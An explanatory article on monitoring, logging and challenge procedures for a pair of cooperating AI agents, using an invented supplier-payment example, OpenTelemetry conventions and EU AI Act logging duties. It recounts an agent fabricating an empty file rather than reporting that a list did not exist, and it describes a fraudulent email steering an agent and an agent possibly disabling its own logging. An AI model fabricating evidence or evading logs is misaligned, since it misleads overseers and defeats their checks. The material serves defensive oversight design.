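# Monitoring and logging a pair of cooperating AI agents

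## What it means to monitor two AI agents that work together

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools such as a database or a payment system, reads the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from an ordinary prompt, because it lets the system change its approach when a step goes badly.

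Two agents, which engineers also call nodes, form a pair when they work on one task and pass work to each other. A handoff occurs when one agent passes a task, message or file to the other. The log is the time-ordered record of events. A monitor is a program, model or person that reads the log while the agents are running and can raise an alarm. A trace is the set of log entries for a single task, linked so that someone can follow its steps across both agents.

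### How two agents divide a task

One common division is between a proposer and a checker. In *PoTRE* (2026), which applies this to finance, one model is instructed to act as a senior financial architect and answers a question. Another, instructed to act as an auditor, returns a critique and a verdict of approved or rejected. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) calls this the maker-checker split and explains that whoever produces work should not also approve it. Companies have long applied the same rule to staff who handle money.

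In other pairs, one agent plans and the other carries out the plan. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system that runs engineering simulations, a planning agent turns an approved problem specification into a plan. An execution agent then works from that plan alone, so it has no access to any details of the specification that the plan leaves out. A pair can also consist of two specialists, such as a chatbot that takes an employee's travel request and a booking agent that buys the ticket.

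*Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) lists three channels between agents. The system can paste one agent's earlier text into the other's prompt, the agents can exchange messages in a fixed format, or they can read and write a shared memory. Shared files work much like shared memory, and some designs allow no other channel. In *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, agents communicate only through structured files. There is no settled answer to how much one agent should pass to another. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) compared five strategies, including sending the full output, only the conclusion, or only the finished work product, in two kinds of multi-agent system and at three model sizes. No strategy did well in every setting, and a short message could still omit what the next agent needed.

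### A running example: supplier payments

Suppose a company uses agent A to prepare supplier payments and agent B to check them before release. All the numbers here are invented. Agent A prepares 1,000 payments a day, and 40 of them are wrong. Each wrong payment that goes out costs the company $400. A human review of one payment takes 6 minutes and costs $4.

Without any checking, the company loses 40 × $400 = $16,000 a day. Having people review everything would take 100 hours a day, the work of twelve or thirteen full-time staff, and cost $4,000. Full review would pay for itself if the reviewers caught at least a quarter of the errors, but it would remove most of the benefit of having the agents. The company would like B to clear most payments and people to review only those where a check is worth the $4 it costs.

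### Why two single-agent monitors are not enough

Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, give a formal model of a multi-agent system. They report no experiments, but the model is enough to locate the problem. For two agents, the state of the system at step *t* is

s(t) = (M, C_A, C_B, G, E)

where M is the shared memory, C_A and C_B are the agents' separate contexts (the instructions, conversation and working notes that each model has to go on), G is the state of the coordinating software and E is the outside world. When A acts, its choice depends on C_A and M. When B acts, its choice depends on C_B and M. Whatever sits only in C_A has no influence on B unless a handoff carries it across, and a monitor that reads only B's side has the same gap.

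In the payments example, A might read a fraudulent email announcing that a supplier has changed banks. A updates the supplier record and prepares a payment to the new account. B compares the payment with the supplier record, finds that they match and approves the payment. Monitoring each agent separately would show a routine update by A and a correct comparison by B. Only a trace that covers both agents would show that B checked the payment against a record A had changed minutes earlier.

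Reid and colleagues found that tightly scoped commercial systems often pass the entire original context along with the task, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. In the example, B would then have the email too, though it might still accept A's interpretation of it.

That is a separate difficulty: one agent's output becomes the other's premise. *Dittany* (2026) describes the usual course of such a failure, in which an intermediate result looks plausible but lacks support and the next agent builds a well-formed continuation on top of it. A monitor that judges each output by whether it is well formed has nothing to flag. Paduraru and colleagues propose to measure the problem directly. They break the final answer into single claims, look in the trace for evidence behind each one, and compute

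H_prop = (claims that lack support and that later steps use) / (all claims)

The measure requires the trace of the whole task, because the evidence may be missing from one agent's work while the later use happens in the other's. It also requires a way to decide what counts as support, and if a language model makes that decision, its mistakes will affect the measure.

In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues recount that o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name instead of reporting that there was no list. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, while humans repeatedly told them it was not real. Creating a file is routine,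 so a monitor on Sonnet alone would have had little reason to flag it. These were older models, and a single case does not show how often this happens. However, Reid and colleagues also cite a measurement by Barrak on a chain of planner, executor and critic agents. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

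Both agents may also err on the same cases. Suppose B catches 90% of wrong payments and its misses are unrelated to the cause of A's errors. Then 4 of the 40 wrong payments go out, at a cost of $1,600 a day. If half of the 40 instead come from an invoice layout that both agents misread in the same way, B passes all 20 of those and 2 of the rest, and the loss is $8,800 a day. In both cases, B's own monitor shows it approving some payments and rejecting others, as a working checker would. Reid and colleagues trace such correlated errors to shared models, training or prompts.

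*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) finds that systems often measure whether each agent is consistent with itself, but seldom whether the agents are consistent with each other. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes more generally that checking every component cannot replace checking the system. It cites a taxonomy built from 1,642 traces of multi-agent systems, which sorts failures into faults of system design, misalignment between agents, and faults in verifying the finished task. Monitoring each agent is still worthwhile, because chains of error usually begin with one agent's mistake and are easiest to stop there.

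### Four working parts, and their other names

A challenge path, more commonly called verification, is a fixed procedure for handling an objection, including who may raise it and who settles it. In the payments example, B disputes an amount, and a rule set in advance determines whether a program, a person or a correction from A settles the dispute.

A confidence limit is the score below which work may not continue without review. The score is meant to estimate how likely an output is to be correct. The limit is not an endpoint of a statistical confidence interval. Researchers usually call this practice selective prediction or abstention.

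In a hold, the system prepares an action but blocks it until an authorised reviewer decides whether to allow it. For example, a payment instruction may be complete, but no money moves while it is on hold. Most engineers would call this human approval, or a human in the loop.

An explanation check tests whether the reason an agent gives matches the record and whether it affected the decision. If B rejects an invoice as a duplicate, the check is to look for the earlier invoice, then rerun B without it and see whether B still rejects the new one. Researchers call this faithfulness testing.

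None of these names is standard. *VReAct* (2026) criticizes the use of "verification" in writing on agents for self-critique, confidence estimation, the reranking of answers and formal proof, among other things, so that one word can cover both a challenge path and a confidence limit. It reserves the word for a verdict that a separate component gives and the controlling software enforces. The parts also overlap in real systems. *FinVerify* (2026), which checks the claims of financial agents, can accept, reject or abstain, like a system with a confidence limit, but it decides by fixed rules after a language model has structured the inputs. On multi-step agent answers, it raised the share of accepted claims that were correct from 56.4% to 76.7% while reaching a decision on 81.2% of cases.

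Anyone evaluating a product needs to ask what its "verification" does, including what happens when the check breaks down. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) runs a rule-based verifier and a language-model checker on the same handoffs, and it counts an unreadable verdict from the language model as no objection. The experiment uses that setting because a monitor that produced no verdict would also raise no objection. This would be a poor default for a payment system, since money would be released every time the checker broke down.

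### Monitoring, testing and investigation

The word "monitoring" also has a broad and a narrow sense. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, uses it for any measurement made after a system goes into operation, including field studies and incident tracking. In the narrow sense, monitoring means watching agents as they run, in time to change the outcome. This is close to what Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* calls real-time failure detection, in which automated systems follow the agents' behaviour as it happens, flag anomalies, and halt the work or pass it to a person.

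Testing before deployment does not replace monitoring. The company can run A and B on a thousand old invoices with known errors and count how many errors get through. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that such assessments cover failures somebody anticipated, under controlled conditions. Rao and colleagues add that a model may give different outputs for the same input, so passing the test does not guarantee that the agents will avoid errors in daily use. The old invoices also won't include a layout introduced next month.

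Investigation starts after the harm has happened, when a supplier complains and someone must find out which step went wrong. *AgentForesight* (2026) similarly distinguishes research that attributes failures from finished logs from research on auditors that run alongside the agents. Investigators and monitors can use the same log, but an investigator can spend a week on a trace, whereas a payment monitor has only until the payment is released. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions, deleting data and sending communications as irreversible actions, and argues that irreversibility is one of the factors that make real-time detection necessary.

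### The state of practice in 2026

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (July 2026), Srikumar, who works at the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Nguyen write that the infrastructure for monitoring agents is not yet mature enough for the volume and complexity of current deployments. The first obstacle they describe is logging. A bank that recorded every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange between agents would face impractical storage and processing costs, and the data would still be split among several parties that do not share it. Automated detection adds further computing costs, and its alerts go to human reviewers who may already have too many.

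Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies match the amount of monitoring to the risk of each deployment, a decision that now tends to depend on engineering budgets. They cite Anthropic's filters for harmful model output as an encouraging precedent. The filters at first added 23% to computing costs, but running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the small share it flagged cut the added cost to about 1%. A similar saving for a pair of payment agents would depend on how many of their errors a light check can catch, and an error that both agents share may look ordinary. Srikumar and Nguyen also answer the objection that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of watching them. They agree that restrictions matter, but argue that someone has to predict a failure before a restriction can prevent it.

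They also call for a shared format for traces, which the industry lacks. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, by Partnership on AI, reports a more basic problem, which is that the software frameworks companies use to build agents do not consistently generate the records needed for monitoring.

Surveys support this, though the available ones come from companies that sell monitoring tools. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports on a Splunk survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals. Of these, 85% said it was important to see when a model invents an answer, 58% said they could reliably catch it, and 38% said their organisation had not decided who is responsible for a misbehaving agent. In Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026), only 47% of the engineers and developers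 who build such systems said they could easily trace a failure from end to end, and 62% named agent behaviour, including what happens between agents, as a blind spot. These are self-reports, and respondents who say they reliably catch invented answers may not know about the ones they missed.

There is little experience of operating agents in pairs. Reid and colleagues concluded from consultations with industry that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another in mid-2026. The main exception was coding, where commercial tools already start several worker agents on parts of one job.

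## Recording what the two agents do

A monitor can only use what the log contains, and nobody can add a missing field after the event. But it is hard to choose the fields in advance. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European edition of a draft international standard on logging for AI systems, acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what they need to log until the system is running. For a pair of agents, the ways one can affect the other give a reasonable starting list.

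### What the log has to contain

According to the CEN draft, an ordinary log entry can include the time, a source identifier, an event type code, the data itself and a severity level. For agents, each running copy, or instance, needs its own source identifier, which the company never reuses. The payments company may run twenty copies of agent A at once, all with the same name and instructions. Each copy has its own context, so one that has picked up a bad instruction from an email can make errors that the other nineteen do not.

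Each entry also needs a trace identifier, which the coordinating software assigns when the task starts and must pass along at every handoff. When A sends B a message, the software can put the identifier in the message header. A file that A leaves for B to collect has no message header, so the software has to store the identifier with the file. A payment that waits overnight for a reviewer must also keep its identifier when it resumes, or the log will show the two parts of the task as unrelated.

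The log should record the model version and prompt version for every model call. Companies often request a model by a general name and let the provider choose the exact version. The provider could then replace the model, and agent A's error rate could change even if the company changed nothing.

For each handoff, the log should include both the text that A sent and the text that B's model received. The two can differ because the software in between may shorten a long message or paste in only part of it. For each tool call, the log should include the result as well as the arguments. If it includes only A's request to update a supplier record, a reader can't tell whether the update succeeded.

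For each change to a file or shared memory, the log needs to record the old version, the new version, the instance that made the change, and the input that led to it. In the fraud example from the previous section, that input is an email. Software can record with certainty that A wrote the new account number and which documents A had read by then, but which of those documents led A to make the change has to be inferred. If A names one, the log should mark this as A's own statement.

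Finally, the log should record decisions about the work: confidence scores and the method that produced them, challenges, holds, and each human decision with the reviewer's identity and the material on their screen. Missing decisions also matter. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on logging under the EU AI Act, defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur. If a payment goes out without B's check, the log will have no entry for the check, and a monitor can detect the omission only if it has a record that the check was due.

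### Traces and spans in OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for records of running software. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation with a start, an end, a name and a set of attributes. A span also includes the trace identifier and the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. Software can use these two identifiers to rebuild a task as a tree.

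OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* set out names for the operations of agents. An `invoke_agent` span covers one run of an agent, an `execute_tool` span covers one use of a tool, and a `chat` span covers one call to a model. For a supplier payment, the tree might look like this:

```
invoke_workflow supplier-payment
├── invoke_agent payment-preparer
│   ├── execute_tool read_mail
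│   ├── chat
│   ├── execute_tool update_supplier
│   └── execute_tool prepare_payment
└── invoke_agent payment-checker
    ├── execute_tool read_supplier
    └── chat
```

Here a coordinating program calls A and then B, so their spans appear side by side in the tree. If A called B itself, B's span would sit inside A's, and the tree would show that A received the verdict and decided what to do with it, which is important when B is a checker.

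The attribute `gen_ai.agent.name` holds a readable name such as "payment-checker", and other attributes hold the agent's identifier and version. OpenTelemetry's example of an agent identifier looks like one for a stored assistant. Two copies started from the same assistant would share it, so the company would need another field to identify each copy. The conversation identifier, `gen_ai.conversation.id`, links the messages of one session. It cannot replace the trace identifier, because one session with A may cover fifty invoices.

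OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* have separate attributes for the model the software requested and the model that responded. In an example from *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide by the database company Greptime, the software requests `gpt-4o` and the August 2024 version of that model responds.

A log that follows these conventions can still be nearly useless for monitoring a pair of agents. OpenTelemetry requires only two attributes on every agent span, the type of operation and the provider of the model. Most others, including the agent's name, are recorded only if the software has the information. Prompts and messages aren't recorded unless the developer turns that on. With the default settings, the trace of the fraudulent payment would show that both agents called a model, but not the email or anything that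 A told B.

The conventions also lack names for some events. OpenTelemetry's agent page lists eight types of operation, none of which is a challenge, a hold or a human approval. Greptime describes a separate event for quality evaluation results, and that event could carry a confidence score. The company has to define its own entries for the rest and make sure both agents use them.

Traces can break where one program hands work to another. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside programs. Greptime explains that the agent and the MCP server often produce separate, unconnected traces. OpenTelemetry has since added conventions for MCP in which both sides pass along the trace identifier and parent span in a standard format, so the server's span appears beneath the agent's. The same method works for a handoff between A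 and B if both implement it.

OpenTelemetry's software normally sends a span to storage when the operation ends. A hold that lasts from five in the afternoon until the next morning would therefore be missing from the trace all night, when a monitor should be counting unreviewed payments. A crash can also prevent a span from ever reaching storage. It is safer to write one entry when a hold begins and another when it ends.

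Accounts conflict on whether OpenTelemetry's conventions became stable in June 2026. OpenTelemetry's pages listed them as "Development" in April. In May, Greptime found that they were still in "Development", with no public timetable for a stable version, but thought it reasonable to build on them because the main concepts had settled. Developers can check the current status at the top of each OpenTelemetry page before building.

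Even with a stable version of the conventions, two agents could log in different formats, because OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing logging libraries to keep their old format as the default and have users opt in to the new one. Version 1.37 renamed the attribute for the model provider and changed how spans store chat history. If A's library uses the old attribute name and B's uses the new one, a search for either name will find only one agent's records. The log should therefore record which version of the conventions each agent uses.

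### Capturing events outside the agents

Log entries that an agent writes itself are prone to the same kinds of error as the rest of its output, because the agent produces them in the same way. In the AI Village case, a log of the agents' messages would have shown several agents agreeing that a contact list existed, while a check of the file system would have shown that the file was empty.

The more reliable method is to record events where requests leave the agent. A gateway, a program between the agent and the outside world, can copy every model call and tool call as it passes. The CEN draft allows this, since the logging component may be an external system. Greptime shows a simpler option, in which one line of Python makes a logging library record each call to OpenAI's models. But the library runs in the same program as the agent, so an agent that can run commands on its own machine might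 switch the library off, either by mistake or by following instructions in a malicious document.

A gateway gives much better protection if it runs on a separate machine and holds the passwords for the payment system. A can then move money only through the gateway, which logs each transfer. The gateway still cannot record work that stays on A's machine. If A writes a small program and runs it there, the log may contain the command but not what the program did. As a further check, the company can compare the log with the bank's own records every day. Any payment without a matching log entry points to a gap in the logging.

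Recording can also slow the agents down. An article published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, advises that tools should never wait for the tracing system. Spans collect in memory and go out in batches, and if the tracing system is unreachable, the company loses some records but the agents keep working. This is sensible for records that engineers use to fix bugs, but if payments were recorded this way, money could move without leaving any record.

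CNCF also recommends keeping a second record of every tool call, memory operation and governance decision. Software can add entries to this record but cannot change existing ones. The payments company could write an entry before each irreversible action, refuse to act if the write fails, and add a second entry with the result. The company would have to accept that a log outage would stop payments, since it would never pay without a record. The CEN draft requires the technical documentation to specify such choices, including what happens when the memory for the log fills up.

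### Exposing later changes to the log

Someone who has approved a bad payment may have a reason to edit the log. A hash chain makes such an edit visible. It uses a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different string, and with a modern function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. For the *n*th entry, eₙ, the software stores

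hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

where ‖ means that the software joins the previous hash and the new entry before it applies H. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀.

Suppose an intruder later changes the account number in entry 4. An auditor who recomputes the hash of entry 4 will get a value that differs from the stored h₄. The intruder can replace h₄ as well, but h₅ was computed from the old h₄, so it will no longer match. To hide the change, the intruder has to recompute every hash from h₄ to the end of the log.

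A person with full control of the log can do this in seconds, so the company needs to regularly send the latest hash somewhere that person cannot write to, such as an outside auditor's system. If it sends the hash every hour, the auditor can detect any change to entries more than an hour old. Someone could still alter newer entries, or delete them without breaking the chain. If the two agents run on separate machines, A's machine can also include its latest hash in each handoff, and B's machine can store that hash in its own chain. Anyone who wants to rewrite A's earlier entries then has to alter B's log too.

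The chain protects entries only after the software writes them. If the gateway records the wrong amount, the chain will preserve the wrong amount. It also cannot show an event that the software never recorded.

### Putting events on two machines in order

The fraud example depends on whether B read the supplier record before or after A changed it, and timestamps may show the wrong order. Suppose the clock on A's machine is four seconds fast. A changes the record at 10:02:03, but its machine logs 10:02:07. B reads the record at 10:02:06, and its machine logs the correct time. Anyone who sorts the entries by time will conclude that B read the record first. Computers reduce this error by correcting their clocks over the network, but the agents' software can perform many operations within the error that remains.

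The computer scientist Leslie Lamport published a way to number events across machines in 1978. Each machine keeps a counter and adds one for every event. Every message carries the sender's counter, and the receiver sets its own counter to one more than the larger of the two. If event *x* could have influenced event *y* through these messages, *x* will always have the lower number. But an event can also have a lower number than another without having influenced it.

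To tell these cases apart, each machine can keep two counters, one for its own events and one for the other machine's. When a machine receives a handoff, it takes the larger value for each counter and then adds one to its own. Suppose A's change to the record is the fourth event on its machine and the handoff is the sixth. The change is numbered (4, 0) and the handoff is numbered (6, 0). The handoff's arrival on B's machine is numbered (6, 1), and if B reads the record next, the read is numbered (6, 2). Both numbers for the read are at least as high as those for the change, so the change could have influenced the read. If B had read the record before receiving any message from A, the read would have been numbered (0, 1). Its first number is lower than the change's and its second is higher, so no message connects the two events in either direction.

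The method covers only the channels that carry the counters. If B reads A's change from a shared database, the database has to store the counters with the record. A simpler alternative is to record in each log entry which entry it follows from, and to give every database record a version number.

The CEN draft calls for timestamps accurate enough for the type of event, and says that entries should follow the order of events where technically feasible. The developer must explain and justify the accuracy of the timestamps. For a pair of agents, the explanation should include how far apart their clocks can drift.

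### One payment as a log

The following log covers the fraudulent payment, with invented details. Every entry has the trace identifier P-0417. A-17 and B-04 are the agent instances, and the clock on A's machine is four seconds fast. Here the company has added a rule that holds any payment B checked against a record that the same task had changed.

| No. | Clock | Who acted | Recorded by | What happened | Follows |
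|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:01 | Coordinator | Coordinator | Starts A-17 on invoice 8812, with prompt version 31 | – |
| 2 | 10:02:02 | A-17 | Tool gateway | `execute_tool` read_mail: returns the invoice and message m-88 | 1 |
| 3 | 10:02:05 | A-17 | Model gateway | `chat`: requested and responding model, reference to stored text | 2 |
| 4 | 10:02:07 | A-17 | Tool gateway | `execute_tool` update_supplier: record S-52 goes from version 6 to 7, with a new bank account; A-17 names m-88 as the origin | 3 |
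| 5 | 10:02:08 | A-17 | Tool gateway | `execute_tool` prepare_payment: $400 to the new account | 4 |
| 6 | 10:02:09 | A-17 | Coordinator | Handoff to B-04, with the text sent and the text received | 5 |
| 7 | 10:02:06 | B-04 | Tool gateway | `execute_tool` read_supplier: returns record S-52, version 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 10:02:08 | B-04 | Model gateway | `chat`: approves because the account matches the record, score 0.96 | 7 |
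| 9 | 10:02:08 | Rule | Coordinator | Challenge: this task wrote the version that B-04 read | 4, 8 |
| 10 | 10:02:08 | Coordinator | Payment system | Hold begins | 9 |
| 11 | 11:15:40 | Reviewer R-2 | Review screen | Rejects the payment after phoning the supplier on its old number | 10 |
| 12 | 11:15:41 | Coordinator | Payment system | Cancels the payment and ends the hold | 11 |

Entry 7 has an earlier timestamp than entry 4, but the last column gives the correct order. B's score of 0.96 did not help reveal the error, because B had correctly compared the payment with a record that was wrong.

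Without the version number in entry 7, the log would still show that B read record S-52 after A had changed it, but it would not show which agent made the mistake. Software often keeps temporary copies of records to save time, so B may have received an old copy. If B received version 7, it compared the accounts correctly and was misled by A's change, which calls for a stricter rule on changes to bank details. If B received version 6, which has the old account, it reported a match that did not exist, and B itself needs work.

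The missing field would also have affected the payment. The rule in entry 9 looks up who wrote the version that B read. It can't do this without the version number, so a payment with a score of 0.96 would probably go out.

### How much to keep, and for how long

Companies that find full logging too expensive often keep a sample of traces. With a pair, both agents have to sample the same tasks. If A's software keeps a random 10% of its traces and B's software independently keeps a random 10% of its own, only about 1% of tasks will have a complete trace, or 10 out of 1,000 payments a day. The coordinating software should decide once per task whether to keep the trace, and send that decision to both agents with the trace identifier.

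Even then, a random tenth of the traces would contain only about 4 of the 40 wrong payments. When a supplier complains about one, there is a 90% chance that its trace is missing. The system can instead wait until the task finishes, then keep every trace that includes an error, a challenge, a hold or a low score, plus a random share of the rest. This catches far more interesting cases, but an error that both agents share may produce none of these signs.

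The payments company may not need to sample. Suppose each payment takes six model calls, and each call involves 40 kilobytes of text. Each payment then produces 240 kilobytes, and 1,000 payments a day produce 240 megabytes a day, or about 88 gigabytes a year. At an assumed price of $0.03 per gigabyte per month, storing a full year of text would cost less than $3 a month, while one wrong payment costs $400. A bank with 10 million such tasks a day would collect 2.4 terabytes a day, and searching that text or running a monitor over it would cost much more than storing it. The bank is closer to the situation in which Srikumar and Nguyen call full logging impractical.

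The text is also the most sensitive part of the log. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to contain personal data. Greptime describes three settings: record no text, record it inside the span, or keep it in a separate store with only a reference in the span. The conventions recommend the separate store for sensitive data and large volumes, since it can have its own access rules and deletion dates. Text inside a span is visible to anyone who can open the trace.

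CNCF goes further and calls for removing personal data and passwords before anything enters the audit record, because people will search that record after an incident. But if the software blanks out every bank account number in a payment record, nobody can see that A changed one. The software can instead replace each number with a code computed with a secret key. The same account always gets the same code, so a change stays visible, and people without the key cannot recover the number.

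Deleting an entry breaks the hash chain, so the usual solution is to store the text outside the chain and put only its hash inside. The company can then delete the text without breaking the chain. For short items such as account numbers, the software should add a long random string before computing the hash and delete that string along with the text. Otherwise someone could recover a deleted number by hashing every possible number until one matched.

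How long to keep the text depends on how long errors take to surface. If suppliers complain up to 60 days after a missed payment, a log that deletes everything after 30 days can lose the relevant entries before a complaint arrives. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the draft CEN standard similarly requires logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. However, VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, explains that under the draft ISO/IEC standard only logs with a legal or regulatory purpose should go into long-term storage. The payments company could delete the text after several months and keep the identifiers, versions and hashes for longer.

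### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging duties in the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first is stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The second is AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. The duties probably would not apply to the pair in the running example, because paying suppliers' invoices is not an Annex III area, but they probably would apply to a similar pair that sorted job applications or assessed people for loans.

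According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be designed so that they can automatically record events over their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and let the deployer monitor operation. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while the deployer uses it. A company that builds a pair of agents for its own use can be both.

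Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For all other systems, the provider must decide which events are relevant. The Article does not mention agents or handoffs, so a provider could log each agent separately and believe that it had complied, but it would then have trouble showing how the whole system had worked.

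In the text adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, who must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If A and B come from different suppliers, each supplier may control only half the trace. The company that combines the agents should agree with the suppliers in advance on who stores which logs.

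An amendment has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026, though many web pages still give that date. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU published the amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms the first date. Systems on the market before the relevant date have a grace period under Article 111(2), though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

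### The two draft standards

Article 12 leaves most of the technical detail to standards. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging in AI systems generally. It divides the triggers for an entry into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. VDE lists what an error entry should contain, including the error's severity, the failed operation, any retries, and the escalation and recovery steps. The draft is also relevant to pairs of agents, because the CEN text lists decision handoffs between AI systems as a source of log data. It requires links between related entries where they are needed to manage risk and are technically feasible.

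prEN 18229-1 connects this to European law. CEN defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from automatic logs, how a system was functioning. The account must be sufficient for an authority or the provider to verify that the system kept to its intended purpose and to the version placed on the market. The draft makes ISO/IEC 24970 part of its own requirements. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes this as a deliberate division of labour, in which the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one maps it to the Act.

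The European draft would cover a financial loss only in limited circumstances, because CEN defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it leads to one of these. A company that wants to use its logs to detect wrong payments has to set that aim itself.

Neither standard appears to have been published. Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg standards body's Portail Qualité, still listed both as under development. The German standards institute, DIN, also lists ISO/IEC 24970 at the final-draft stage on its *Artificial intelligence* page.

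CEN's catalogue gives planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. That would leave about six months before the first duties apply. The European standard could come sooner, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) have a temporary rule that lets them skip the formal vote on an AI standard if the comment stage ends with a positive result. They can then deal with the comments in the next version.

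According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard and then decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act only after that citation. Until then, providers can use the drafts as guidance, but they have to justify their choice of log fields themselves.

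## Giving each agent a way to challenge the other

In the log of the fraudulent payment, B approved the payment and a fixed rule flagged it. The challenge process therefore has to handle objections from fixed rules as well as from both agents and the people around them. The company needs to set the steps of this process in advance, because two language models that try to settle a dispute by discussion may agree on the wrong answer.

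### The steps of a challenge

B can challenge A's payments, and A needs to be able to challenge B's decisions, since B might reject a valid invoice as a duplicate. Automated checks and people can also raise challenges. Neither agent should be able to dismiss a challenge to its own output.

The coordinating software sends each payment through the program checks and then to B. A challenge opens when a check fails, when B's reading of the invoice differs from A's, or when a required field is empty. Reid and colleagues use the travel chatbot to show why empty fields matter. When the chatbot passes on a request in free text, the booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket departing from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, the booking agent finds that the departure airport is missing and asks for it.

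An agent that objects must name the disputed item, the evidence and the change it wants. Anyone with access to the invoice can check the objection "Payment P-0522 is for $1,750, but invoice 9035 shows a total of $1,350; change the amount to $1,350", whereas "This payment looks unusual" gives A no specific claim to answer.

If B cannot tell whether to object because it lacks a document, it should be able to ask A for it. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave two agents a puzzle about placing objects in bins, with each agent holding only some of the clues. Agents that could only ask for clues generally solved more puzzles than agents that could only volunteer them, because volunteered clues were often useless to the partner.

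A can accept the objection and correct the payment, withdraw the payment, or contest the objection with evidence. It should not be able to accept the objection without evidence. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that models were more likely to abandon a right answer after seeing wrong answers from other agents than to fix a wrong answer after seeing correct ones. It recommends treating another agent's answer as a claim to check against the input. If A corrects the payment, the new version has to pass all the checks again.

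The number of rounds has to be small. *VReAct* allows each stage a fixed number of rejections, after which the agent stops and reports which stage failed and what evidence the verifier had. One objection, one answer and one reply are probably enough for payments. Reid and colleagues note that false agreement tends to build up gradually over many rounds, so an agreement that A and B reach in the sixth round is weaker evidence than one they reach in the first.

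If the agents still disagree, a program decides any point it can look up, such as whether two amounts match. A person decides the rest. The coordinating software enforces the decision, so A cannot treat it as advice.

The payment stays blocked throughout, even if B crashes or returns a verdict that the software can't read. Other payments continue unless they depend on the disputed item. If the dispute concerns a supplier's bank account, every payment to that supplier has to wait. A later section explains how a person reviews a blocked payment and how work resumes.

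Here is one challenge, with invented details:

| Step | Who acts | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B-04 | Objects to the amount in P-0522, version 1: the payment is $1,750 and invoice 9035 shows $1,350. Seeks a change to $1,350 |
| 2 | Coordinator | Blocks P-0522 |
| 3 | A-17 | Contests: purchase order 611 is for $1,750 |
| 4 | B-04 | Maintains the objection: the delivery note lists $400 of the order as missing |
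| 5 | Program | Compares the payment with the invoice total, finds a difference and upholds the objection |
| 6 | A-17 | Prepares version 2, for $1,350 |
| 7 | Program, then B-06 | Check version 2 and find no fault |
| 8 | Coordinator | Releases version 2 |

B-06 is a new copy of B that has not taken part in the dispute. The log should also record every check that led to no objection. Otherwise nobody can compute how often B objects or review the payments it wrongly approved.

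### What misses and needless objections cost

Suppose B misses 20% of the 40 wrong payments each day. Then 8 go out, and B challenges the other 32. If B also challenges 5% of the 960 correct payments, that adds 48 challenges, for a total of 80 a day, of which 32 are justified.

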